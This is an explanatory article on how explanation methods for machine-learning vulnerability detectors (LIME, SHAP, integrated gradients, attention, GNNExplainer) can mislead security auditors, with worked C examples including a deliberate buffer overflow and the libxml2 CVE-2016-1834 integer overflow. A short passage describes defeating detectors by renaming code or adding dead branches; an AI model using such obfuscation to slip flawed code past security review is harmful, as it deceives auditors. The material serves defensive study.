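# How spurious features and obfuscation mislead explanations of code models in security auditing

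## Learned vulnerability detectors and what an auditor needs from an explanation

Security auditors examine programs for flaws that an attacker could use. They read code by hand, run the program on hostile inputs, and use static analysis tools, which look for flaws without running the program. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained machine-learning models to estimate the probability that a piece of code is vulnerable or, in malware analysis, malicious. The estimate comes without reasons, so researchers have added explanation methods, most of which score parts of the code by how much they contributed to it. An auditor needs these scores to lead to a real flaw, not just to something that tended to accompany flaws in the training data.

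### What a detector computes

*Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning* (Ganz, 2023) defines a vulnerability as a software defect that lets an adversary violate a security goal (confidentiality, integrity or availability) through a specific input. For this to happen, the adversary must control some input, the program must fail to check it properly, and the input must reach an operation worth attacking. Papers in this area often refer to two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a number to each disclosed vulnerability.

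Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, write a detector as a function

$$f(x) = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid x),$$

which maps a piece of code x to its probability of being vulnerable. The definition is broad enough to take in older rule-based tools. Flawfinder, for example, searches C code for risky function names such as `strcpy` and ranks the hits by risk, which amounts to a crude version of the same probability. In a learned detector, numerical weights replace the rules, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of example functions. The user then picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. No threshold gives a perfect tool. Whether a program contains a given flaw is undecidable in general, so any static detector, learned or not, will miss some flaws or raise some false alarms, and someone has to check what it reports.

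The following C function, adapted from Ganz's thesis, copies a string and contains a real flaw:

```c
1  char *flawed_strdup(const char *input) {
2      char *copy;
3      copy = malloc(strlen(input));
4      strcpy(copy, input);
5      return copy;
6  }
```

A string in C ends with a zero byte, which `strcpy` copies but `strlen` does not count. Line 3 therefore reserves one byte too few, and line 4 writes past the end of the buffer. Changing the argument of `malloc` to `strlen(input) + 1` fixes the overflow.

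A detector can process this function as a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text such as `copy`, `=` and `malloc`. The usual model for sequences is the transformer, a neural network that updates its representation of each token with a weighted mix of information from the other tokens. Developers typically pretrain it on a large body of code and then fine-tune it on labelled functions.

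Other detectors take a graph. The syntax tree records how expressions nest. For example, the assignment on line 3 contains a call to `malloc`, which contains a call to `strlen`, which contains `input`. Control flow links statements in the order in which they can run. Here they run straight from top to bottom, but an `if` would add a branch. Data flow links the places where a program writes a variable to the places where it reads it, so `input` runs from the parameter list into both `strlen` and `strcpy`, and `copy` runs from line 3 to lines 4 and 5. This flaw is easiest to see in the data flow, because the buffer's size and its contents both come from `input` and nothing adds the extra byte to the size.

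A graph neural network starts with a vector of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it with the vectors of neighbouring nodes, so that after several rounds each node carries information about the code around it. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, combined the syntax tree, control flow, data flow and the plain order of tokens in one graph. Their update for node j is

$$h_j^{(t)} = \mathrm{GRU}\Big(h_j^{(t-1)}, \sum_p a_{j,p}^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

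where h is the node's vector, a is what arrives along edges of type p, and GRU is a small network that decides how much of the old vector to keep. Further layers then condense all the node vectors into a single probability for the function.

### Where the labels come from

Training a detector takes thousands of labelled functions, and having experts label that many is expensive. Dataset builders usually take the labels from security patches instead. When developers fix a vulnerability, the project's history keeps the code from before and after the commit (the recorded change). Dataset builders label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable, and the new version and the functions the commit didn't change as safe.

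*A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes BigVul, a dataset built by crawling the CVE database, following its links to public repositories and extracting 4,432 vulnerability-fixing commits from 348 projects. For the Devign dataset, Zhou and colleagues searched the histories of four large C projects for commit messages with security-related keywords, and a team of professionals spent around 600 hours sorting the results by hand. They publicly released the data for two of the projects, QEMU and FFmpeg.

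Both datasets label a function vulnerable if a security fix changed it, which can produce wrong labels. For example, a fix for a buffer overflow may add a size parameter to one function, which forces a small edit in every function that calls it, and all the callers are then labelled vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, re-examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset and found that fewer than half of the labels were correct. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found an even lower share for Devign and cite an equally low one for BigVul from an earlier check.

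Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul in response. It counts a function as vulnerable only if it is the only function that a security commit changed, or if the expert description in the US National Vulnerability Database names either the function or a file in which it was the only function changed. They also removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that a model trains on older code and is tested on newer code.

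| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Labelled safe | "Vulnerable" labels that held up on manual checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 11,823 | 253,096 | 25% (Ding and colleagues), 39% (Risse and colleagues) |
| Devign | 27,652 | 31,313 | 24% (Ding and colleagues), 47% (Risse and colleagues) |
| PrimeVul | 6,968 | 228,800 | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling rule (Ding and colleagues) |

StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 68.26% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The same BigVul-trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised that only to 18.05%. PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in 2.30% of the test pairs and called both safe in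 88.30%. The equivalent test for `flawed_strdup` would be to tell `strlen(input)` from `strlen(input) + 1`. A good score on BigVul is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises flaws, and explanations of its verdicts are open to the same doubt.

### What the auditor has to establish

If a detector gives a function a score of 0.93, the auditor still has to find out whether there is a flaw, where it is, how an attacker's input could reach it, and what evidence supports the claim well enough for a developer to act.

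Smith, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Questions Developers Ask While Diagnosing Potential Security Vulnerabilities with Static Analysis*, watched ten developers assess four potential vulnerabilities in a Java medical-records system that they already knew. The developers asked 559 questions, including where a value came from and where the program used it later. Such questions matter in one of the four cases because a method that looks dangerous is called only by the project's own test code. The method opens a file without sanitising its path and runs the contents as database commands.

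Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025) turned such needs into a report format in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*. Each report must state what the problem is, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker would exploit it. It must also trace data from its untrusted source to the critical operation and list the tools that produced the report. In a study with 25 developers, participants took 67% as long with these reports as with the output of two existing tools, and wrote more correct fixes.

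Even a single vulnerability can have several defensible locations. Ganz and colleagues discuss a flaw in the XML library libxml2 (CVE-2016-1834) in which one function counts the characters of a string in an integer that overflows if the string is long enough. Read alone, this function looks like a harmless counting loop. A second function uses the resulting negative length to size a buffer, and the program crashes some lines later, when it copies data into the buffer. The maintainers patched the second function to check that the length is not negative.

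That case is typical. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions as truly vulnerable, and in no case was the function's own code enough to establish the flaw. Usually, it was also necessary to know how another function that it called behaved, or what values its callers could pass in. Yet 88% of the 81 papers in their survey of leading venues from 2020 to 2024 define detection as judging one function in isolation, so the detector's input omits the code needed to decide. PrimeVul's cleaner labels do not supply this missing context. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that PrimeVul's construction isolates changes to single functions as far as possible, but deciding whether such a function is vulnerable still requires knowledge of the code around it.

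### Faithfulness and veracity

Most explanation methods for detectors are forms of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. A heatmap shows these scores over the code by token, line or graph node. A snippet-level explanation is instead a selected fragment, such as a few lines, a whole function or a subgraph.

An explanation can be accurate about the detector without being accurate about the code, and vice versa. For example, a detector trained on artificial test programs, where the vulnerable ones contain words like "bad" or "flawed", might learn to flag `flawed_strdup` because of its name. Zhou and colleagues complain that the code in one earlier training set had "good" and "bad" written into it. For such a detector, a heatmap that highlights the name on line 1 correctly shows what the detector used but doesn't help an auditor find the missing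 byte. If the heatmap instead highlights `malloc(strlen(input))` on line 3, it marks the flaw exactly but misrepresents why the detector flagged the function.

The line 1 heatmap is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The line 3 heatmap has veracity, Ganz and colleagues' term for how well the highlighted lines correspond to the actual task, in this case the real flaw. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the answer.

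An auditor checking a single alarm would prefer a heatmap that highlights line 3. But to decide whether to rely on this detector for the next thousand functions, an auditor needs the heatmap that highlights line 1, because it shows that the detector is responding to the name and would miss the same flaw under an innocent one.

Both properties differ from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has serious consequences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern that a language model's persuasive explanation can hide that a spurious correlation produced the answer.

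### Spurious features, obfuscation and provenance

The function name in this example is a spurious feature, a property of code that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make code vulnerable or malicious. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) describes how the features that can mislead a detector depend on its input. Token-based detectors can be misled by names and formatting. Graph-based detectors often replace names with placeholders such as `VAR1`, but they can still respond to nodes and edges unrelated to the flaw, such as those from a print statement or a branch that never runs (`if (5 != 5) return;`).

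Adding that branch to `flawed_strdup`, or renaming the function, is a semantics-preserving transformation, which changes how the code looks but not what it does. Such a transformation counts as obfuscation when its purpose is to make code hard to understand or analyse. Renaming the function to `f1` would leave the overflow in place but stop the imagined detector from flagging it.

*PROV-DM*, a W3C standard for recording where things come from, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality and reliability. A provenance record for a detector's verdict would hold the program facts behind it (say, the data-flow path from `strlen` into `malloc`), the training examples that shaped it, and the settings of the method that produced the explanation, whereas a heatmap contains only positions and scores.

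### Older detectors and auditing in 2026

Much of the measured evidence on how these explanations fail comes from small detectors from 2018 to 2023, namely graph networks such as Devign and transformers the size of CodeBERT (125 million parameters). In *SoK*, a survey of 149 papers on machine learning for code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that large language models have dominated this research since 2023. As of 2026, auditors increasingly use such models directly, or as agents that read files and run tools across a whole codebase.

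The output is then often a written argument. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, prompt a language model to infer what a function's developer assumed and to state the conditions under which that assumption fails. Their system, CREED, correctly explained the root cause of 39 out of 50 recent vulnerabilities, and produced 7.9 findings for each vulnerability it correctly explained. Error rates from the older detectors are therefore a poor guide to how often a current tool is wrong. The distinction between faithfulness and veracity also applies to written explanations. Liu and Böhme match CREED's findings against the known patches, which tests whether an explanation is true of the code but not whether it describes how the model reached its verdict.

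## How attribution methods turn a verdict into highlighted code

A detector returns one number for a whole function, but a heatmap assigns a number to every token, line or node. Some attribution methods get those numbers by rerunning the detector on altered code. Others take derivatives of its output or use the network's intermediate values. Two methods can therefore highlight different parts of a function for the same verdict.

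Suppose a detector responds to just two features of `flawed_strdup`: the word `flawed` in the function's name and the call to `strcpy`. It returns 0.1 if the code has neither, 0.8 if it has either one, and 0.9 if it has both. The features are redundant, since either is nearly enough for the full score. The original function has both, so it scores 0.9. Attribution methods differ in how much of that score they credit to each feature.

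### Removing features: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion needs only the code and a detector to run it through. It removes one feature at a time, or overwrites it with a blank token, and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Here x is the original code and x without i is the same code with feature i removed. Removing either the word `flawed` or `strcpy` alone lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.8, so each feature gets a score of 0.1. The scores are small because the remaining feature keeps the probability high, so an auditor would see a confident verdict with two faint highlights.

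LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind, removes many features at once. It generates random versions of the input with some words switched off, runs the classifier on each version, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i.$$

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if the version keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't. The fit minimises a weighted squared error,

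$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where D is the distance between the altered version and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. LIME also caps the number of words with non-zero weight at a number K that the user chooses. What comes out is a list of at most K words, each with a positive or negative weight.

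LIME can expose a spurious feature. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The two-feature example has four versions of the code. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives each feature a score of 0.4. If the original has weight 1, each version with one feature missing has weight 0.5 and the version with neither has weight 0.1, both scores fall to 0.22. As σ shrinks further, they approach the occlusion score of 0.1. Changing the width σ can therefore change the heatmap scores by up to a factor of four in this example, even with the same detector and code. On real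 inputs, random sampling adds further variation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty.

The equal-weight fit also has a constant term of 0.25, so it predicts 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.05 for the original function, above the maximum probability of 1. A linear fit can't match a detector whose output levels off. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the sampled versions and reporting the result to the user.

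Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where F is the set of all features and f(S) is the detector's output when only the features in S are present. This amounts to adding the features in every possible order, noting how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averaging. If `flawed` arrives first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.8, a gain of 0.7. If it arrives second, it raises the output from 0.8 to 0.9, a gain of 0.1. The average is 0.4, and `strcpy` gets the same. The two scores add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between having both features and having neither.

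Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant term and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input scores zero. (The `+ 1` missing from `flawed_strdup` can therefore never light up.)
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

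They also showed how to get Shapley values from LIME's regression by replacing its distance weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where M is the number of features and |z′| is the number kept. This version is called Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the line through the detector's true output at both ends. In the example the constant must be 0.1 and the two scores must add up to 0.8, and symmetry then gives 0.4 each.

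Exact Shapley values require the detector's output on every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added token. Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of these subsets. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco et al., 2026) estimates that it needs about 3,048 runs of the model to explain one prediction from 500 tokens.

The Shapley value of 0.4 is easy to misread as the effect of deleting `strcpy` from this function. That deletion would lower the detector's output by 0.1, which is the correct occlusion score. The Shapley value is a fair share of the total, averaged over situations that include one where the word `flawed` is already gone. An auditor needs the occlusion score to predict the effect of a single edit, but the Shapley value is better for learning what the detector responds to.

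### Following the gradient: integrated gradients

A neural detector turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and its output varies smoothly with those numbers. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number. It takes little compute, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the increase, although it caused all of it.

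Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs access to the network's gradients and a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any features. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. For code, the method computes a value for each dimension of a token's embedding and adds these values to get the token's score. The scores can be positive or negative, and they sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

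Applying this to the two-feature example requires defining the detector's score when features are partly present. The simplest choice is f = 0.1 + 0.7a + 0.7b − 0.6ab, where a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). At the original function, where a = b = 1, the gradient for a is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, the same as its occlusion score. Along the straight path, the gradient is 0.7 − 0.6α, which averages 0.4, the same as its Shapley value.

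Integrated gradients doesn't always match Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller on the straight path from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

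They chose integrated gradients for its mathematical properties because they found that experiments couldn't separate a bad attribution method from a bad model, and they argued that these properties uniquely identify the method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply four sets of axioms that do characterise it. The axioms state the properties a user accepts by choosing the method, but they don't show that its scores are the ones a security auditor needs.

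### Reading attention: LineVul

LineVul, by Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, is a transformer detector that fine-tunes CodeBERT on BigVul and explains itself without any extra runs. It uses attention weights, the weights with which a transformer mixes information between tokens. Every layer contains several attention heads, and head h computes

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

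Q and K hold two learned vectors for each token, a "query" and a "key", and d_k is their length. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The entry in row j and column i is the weight that token j puts on token i. Since every token hands out a total of 1, what distinguishes tokens is how much they receive:

$$s_i = \sum_h \sum_j A_{h,j,i}.$$

For each function it flags, LineVul splits the tokens at line breaks, adds up the scores within each line and ranks the lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe using all twelve of CodeBERT's layers, each with twelve attention heads, but *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) states that LineVul takes its line scores from the first layer. The attention weights in that layer depend only on the tokens and their positions, because the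 network has not yet combined any information between tokens.

None of these formulas contains f. The attention scores don't depend on the network's final layer, which converts its internal vectors into a probability. Reversing that layer's weights could change the detector's output from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing any line's score. For the same reason, the four output probabilities in the two-feature example aren't enough to calculate attention scores.

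Fu and Tantithamthavorn reason that the tokens which contribute most to a prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. They note that researchers dispute whether attention measures contribution. Jain and colleagues found that attention weights often fail to correlate with gradient-based importance, while Wiegreffe and colleagues replied that the answer depends on how one defines an explanation. Fu and Tantithamthavorn justify using attention on practical grounds, because it ranked flawed lines higher on BigVul than integrated gradients and two SHAP variants did. This result is evidence that the highlights match real flaws (veracity), but it doesn't show that they reflect what the model relied on (faithfulness).

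Other methods can explain the same detector. Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) applied integrated gradients to LineVul to extract the lines behind its correct predictions. Pintore and colleagues did the same and also used AttnLRP, which passes shares of the output back through the network, layer by layer, to the tokens. Both methods at least connect the scores to the verdict. Attention-based methods are also used with larger models. *LOVA*, the system in *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024), focuses a language model on specific lines and tracks how its attention changes, on the hypothesis that vulnerable lines receive more attention.

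### Cutting out a subgraph: GNNExplainer and IVDetect

For graph neural networks, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. The inputs are the trained network, one graph and the network's prediction for it. The method looks for the subgraph G_S that shares the most information with the prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S).$$

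H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and tunes the strengths by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log P\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \text{penalties}.$$

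Here A is the matrix of edges, M holds one adjustable number per edge, σ maps those numbers to the range from 0 to 1, and y is the predicted label. The penalties favour few edges and push edge strengths towards 0 or 1. A second mask can select node features in the same way. Finally, the method discards edges whose strength is below a threshold, and the remaining subgraph is the explanation.

*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) presents IVDetect, which applies GNNExplainer to code. Each node in IVDetect's graph is a whole statement, and the edges are data and control dependencies. If the detector flags a function, GNNExplainer returns a subgraph of statements and the dependencies between them, so the explanation is snippet-level.

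Li and colleagues give the example of a flaw in a Linux driver for ChromeOS devices (CVE-2016-6156). The driver reads a command from user memory on line 6 and uses the sizes in it to allocate a buffer, then reads the whole command again on line 13. If another thread changes the sizes between the two reads, the later transfer to the device may run past the buffer. The reported subgraph has lines 13–15, 22–23 and 25–27, which include the second read and the transfer but not the first read on line 6.

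GNNExplainer handles redundant features differently from the scoring methods. Suppose the two features in the invented example are edges. Keeping both gives an objective of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and keeping one gives −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The second edge lowers the objective by only about 0.12, so a size penalty between about 0.12 and 2.1 per edge leaves exactly one edge in the explanation, and the choice of edge is arbitrary. The auditor might see `strcpy` and never learn that the detector also responds to the word `flawed`.

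The formula keeps one feature because its objective rewards sufficiency, as *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Li and colleagues, however, explain the idea as a test of necessity, in which an edge belongs in the explanation if removing it changes the detector's decision. Neither feature would pass that test, because removing either one leaves the probability at 0.8 and the function still flagged.

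| Method | What it needs | What comes out | Result for the two redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Detector's outputs | Score per feature | 0.1 each |
| LIME | Detector's outputs, distance weights, limit K | Up to K weighted features | Between 0.1 and 0.4 each, depending on the weights |
| Shapley values | Detector's outputs, a rule for filling in missing features | Score per feature | 0.4 each |
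| Integrated gradients | Gradients, a baseline input | Score per token | 0.4 each |
| LineVul | Attention weights | Ranked lines | Not determined by the outputs |
| GNNExplainer | Gradients, a size penalty | Subgraph | One feature or both, depending on the penalty |

### From token scores to lines

Auditors read lines, so most tools convert token scores into line scores. LineVul does it by adding, and so do Pintore and colleagues, who then rescale the results to run from 0 to 1:

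$$r_l = \sum_{i \in l} s_i.$$

Adding up token scores favours long lines. A line of twenty tokens that score 0.02 each gets 0.40, while a line of three tokens that score 0.10 each gets 0.30 and ranks lower, although each of its tokens scores five times as high. The effect is strongest for attention, because attention weights are never negative, so an extra token can't lower the total. If a network spread its attention evenly over all tokens, LineVul would rank lines by their number of tokens.

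How a model splits words into tokens also matters. CodeBERT's tokenizer breaks uncommon names into pieces. Fu and Tantithamthavorn show it splitting `unPremulSkImageToPremul` into eight, so a line that mentions this function gets eight scores for one name.

Averaging removes the advantage of long lines but can hide a decisive token in them. If one token in a line of twenty scores 0.30 and the rest score zero, the line's average is only 0.015. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) averages on a smaller scale, combining the attention scores of the pieces that make up one element of the syntax tree.

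Adding up the token scores in each line makes sense for Shapley values and integrated gradients because the line totals still account for the whole change in the output. But these scores can be positive or negative, so a strongly positive token and a strongly negative one in the same line can cancel. Pintore and colleagues repeated their measurements with absolute values and got very similar results.

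Adding up the occlusion scores of a line's tokens can badly misstate the line's effect on the output. If the two redundant features were on the same line, their token scores would add up to 0.2, but removing the whole line would lower the output by 0.8. A tool that highlights lines should therefore remove whole lines rather than add up token scores.

With graphs, node scores must also be matched to text. Suppose the four nested syntax-tree nodes on line 3 of `flawed_strdup` (the assignment, the two calls and `input`) each score 0.05. If every parent adds its children's scores to its own, the call to `strlen` gets 0.10, the call to `malloc` 0.15 and the assignment 0.20. The node for the whole function adds up everything below it and, if no scores are negative, gets the highest score whatever the detector did. Spreading scores downwards is no better, because if each node colours all the text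 it covers, `input` receives its own 0.05 plus that of the three nodes above it, making it the brightest word on the line.

*Multi-context Attention Fusion Neural Network for Software Vulnerability Identification* (2021) faces this problem with paths through the syntax tree. Its model assigns attention to whole paths, then scores each node by how much it overlaps with different paths and colours the lines red, orange or yellow. Nodes high in the tree connect many paths, so they can score highly even when no path identifies them specifically. IVDetect avoids most of the difficulty by using one node per statement, but it can't highlight anything smaller.

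Scores can also be combined across many predictions. Khati and colleagues group tokens into syntactic categories, such as conditionals and loops, and total each category's scores over thousands of outputs from code-generating models. They found that one model, codeparrot-small, relied more on indentation and other shallow cues than on the program's logic. These totals show what a model generally relies on, which a single heatmap can't, but they don't identify particular lines.

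### What changes when the input is code

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text and images, which tolerate missing parts. A newsgroup post with a few words deleted still reads like a post, but `flawed_strdup` no longer compiles without the `=` on line 3 or without line 2, which declares `copy`. The detector learned from real functions and has probably never seen anything like these broken versions, so a drop in its output could mean that the deleted token mattered or just that the input had become strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about altered images and suspect that the unfamiliar input combinations used to compute Shapley values could cause similar errors. Their own method has a similar problem when applied to code, because a point halfway between the embeddings of padding and `strcpy` corresponds to no token.

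One remedy is to train the model on incomplete code. Khati and colleagues fine-tuned codeparrot-small for 60,000 steps on inputs from which they had randomly dropped tokens at a rate of 0.5. They could then start from an empty input and repeatedly add the token that most raised the probability of the model's original prediction, until the model made that prediction again. However, the explanation describes the fine-tuned model, which may not rely on the same features as the model before fine-tuning.

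The scores from integrated gradients also depend on the choice of baseline. For code, Pintore and colleagues suggest a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings short functions up to a fixed length. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero. If a detector returned 0.3 for pure padding and 0.9 for the function, the token scores would add up to only 0.6, and no token would account for the other 0.3.

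The choice of baseline also changes what the scores explain. With padding, they explain why the detector's output for this function differs from its output for padding alone. If the baseline were the repaired version of `flawed_strdup`, lined up token by token with the flawed one, only the place where the two versions differ, the missing `+ 1`, could receive nonzero scores. That is much closer to what an auditor wants to know, but an auditor who already had the repaired version wouldn't need the heatmap.

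Input length also limits what these methods can highlight. LineVul reads at most 512 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of the input. Of the 1,055 vulnerable functions that Pintore and colleagues used to test explanations, 426 were too long and lost everything after the 510th token. A flaw in the truncated part can't influence the verdict, and no method can highlight it. Current language models accept much longer inputs, so this problem mainly affects detectors of CodeBERT's generation.

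The parts of a program also depend on one another. Line 4 can use the variable `copy` only because line 2 declares it, and lines 3 and 4 cause the overflow only in combination. To compute SHAP values, Lundberg and Lee fill in missing features with their expected values, and the usual shortcut is to assume that features are independent. For code, this shortcut means combining the kept part of one function with unrelated pieces of others.

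Even with perfect sampling, one score per feature can't show how features combine. Suppose a second detector returns 0.9 if the code contains both the word `flawed` and the call to `strcpy`, and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first changes nothing and the other adds 0.8, so the Shapley values are again 0.4 each. The heatmap is therefore the same for this detector, which needs both features, as for the first, for which either is enough. Occlusion distinguishes them, giving each feature 0.1 for the first detector and 0.8 for the second, but the second detector's scores add up to 1.6, twice the change they are supposed to explain.

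*Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (Zou et al., 2021) presents a framework for interpreting vulnerability detectors that accounts for such dependencies. It searches for a small number of tokens that contribute significantly to the detector's prediction. In the first invented example, a search that tested tokens together would find that removing both features lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1. Removing them one at a time would miss this drop. In the paper's experiments, the framework had higher fidelity to the detector than existing methods, especially when features depended on each other.

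The tokens the framework finds may be spurious even when its explanations have high fidelity. The framework can also produce rules that domain experts can understand and use to accept or reject the detector's outputs. For the invented detector, an accurate rule would include the word `flawed`, which would give an expert good reason to distrust the verdict.

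## Why highlighted lines and snippets are too coarse to establish a flaw

To establish a flaw, an auditor has to work out how an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation and why no check stops it on the way. Highlighted lines can mark some of the places involved, but they don't show how those places are connected, even if the attribution method reports exactly which tokens the detector relied on.

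### One overflow in two functions

In CVE-2016-1834, the libxml2 flaw mentioned earlier, the function `xmlStrncat` appends text to a string and calls `xmlStrlen` to find out how long the string already is. This shortened listing keeps the line numbers that Ganz and colleagues use:

```c
 1  int xmlStrlen(const xmlChar *str) {
 2      int len = 0;
        ...                      // for each character:
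 6          len++;
        ...
 8      return(len);

11  xmlChar *xmlStrncat(xmlChar *cur, const xmlChar *add, int len) {
        ...
23      size = xmlStrlen(cur);
26      ret = (xmlChar *) xmlRealloc(cur, (size + len + 1) * sizeof(xmlChar));
        ...
31      memcpy(&ret[size], add, len * sizeof(xmlChar));
32      ret[size + len] = 0;
```

The counter on line 6 is an `int`, which usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Past that point it typically wraps round to a large negative number and climbs back towards zero. Suppose `cur` holds 2³² − 10 characters (about 4.3 billion) and the program appends 20 more:

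1. Line 23 calls `xmlStrlen`, whose counter wraps round and ends at −10.
2. Line 23 stores −10 in `size`.
3. Line 26 requests −10 + 20 + 1 = 11 bytes.
4. Line 31 copies 20 bytes to position −10, so the first ten land in memory before the buffer.

Ganz and colleagues used three methods to explain the prediction of ReVeal, a graph-network detector: GNNExplainer; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and GradCAM, which uses the node values in the network's last graph layer. They also looked at LineVul's own explanation.

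| Method | Highlighted lines | What those lines do |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6, 8 | Count the characters, return the count |
| GradCAM | 23, 32 | Store the length, write the final zero byte |
| GNNExplainer | 26 | Reserve the memory |
| LineVul | 14, 23, 31 | Test whether there is anything to append, store the length, copy the text |

Every method marks at least one line that contributes to the overflow, but none marks all of them. Ganz and colleagues count lines 8 and 32 as false positives. That seems too strict for line 8, which passes the wrong count to the caller, but reasonable for line 32, which comes after the crash and, in the example above, writes inside the buffer. Together, the three explanations of ReVeal's verdict mark lines 6, 8, 23, 26 and 32, but not the copy on line 31.

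Even the right set of lines would omit most of the numbered steps, and it would not show the order of events. Lines 6 and 8 come first on the page, but the program reaches them from line 23, and ranking lines by score does not show when they run.

The lines also don't show how an attacker gets control of `cur`. Ubuntu's page on the flaw, *CVE-2016-1834* (2016), describes the input as a crafted XML document, but the code that carries text from the document to `xmlStrncat` is in other functions.

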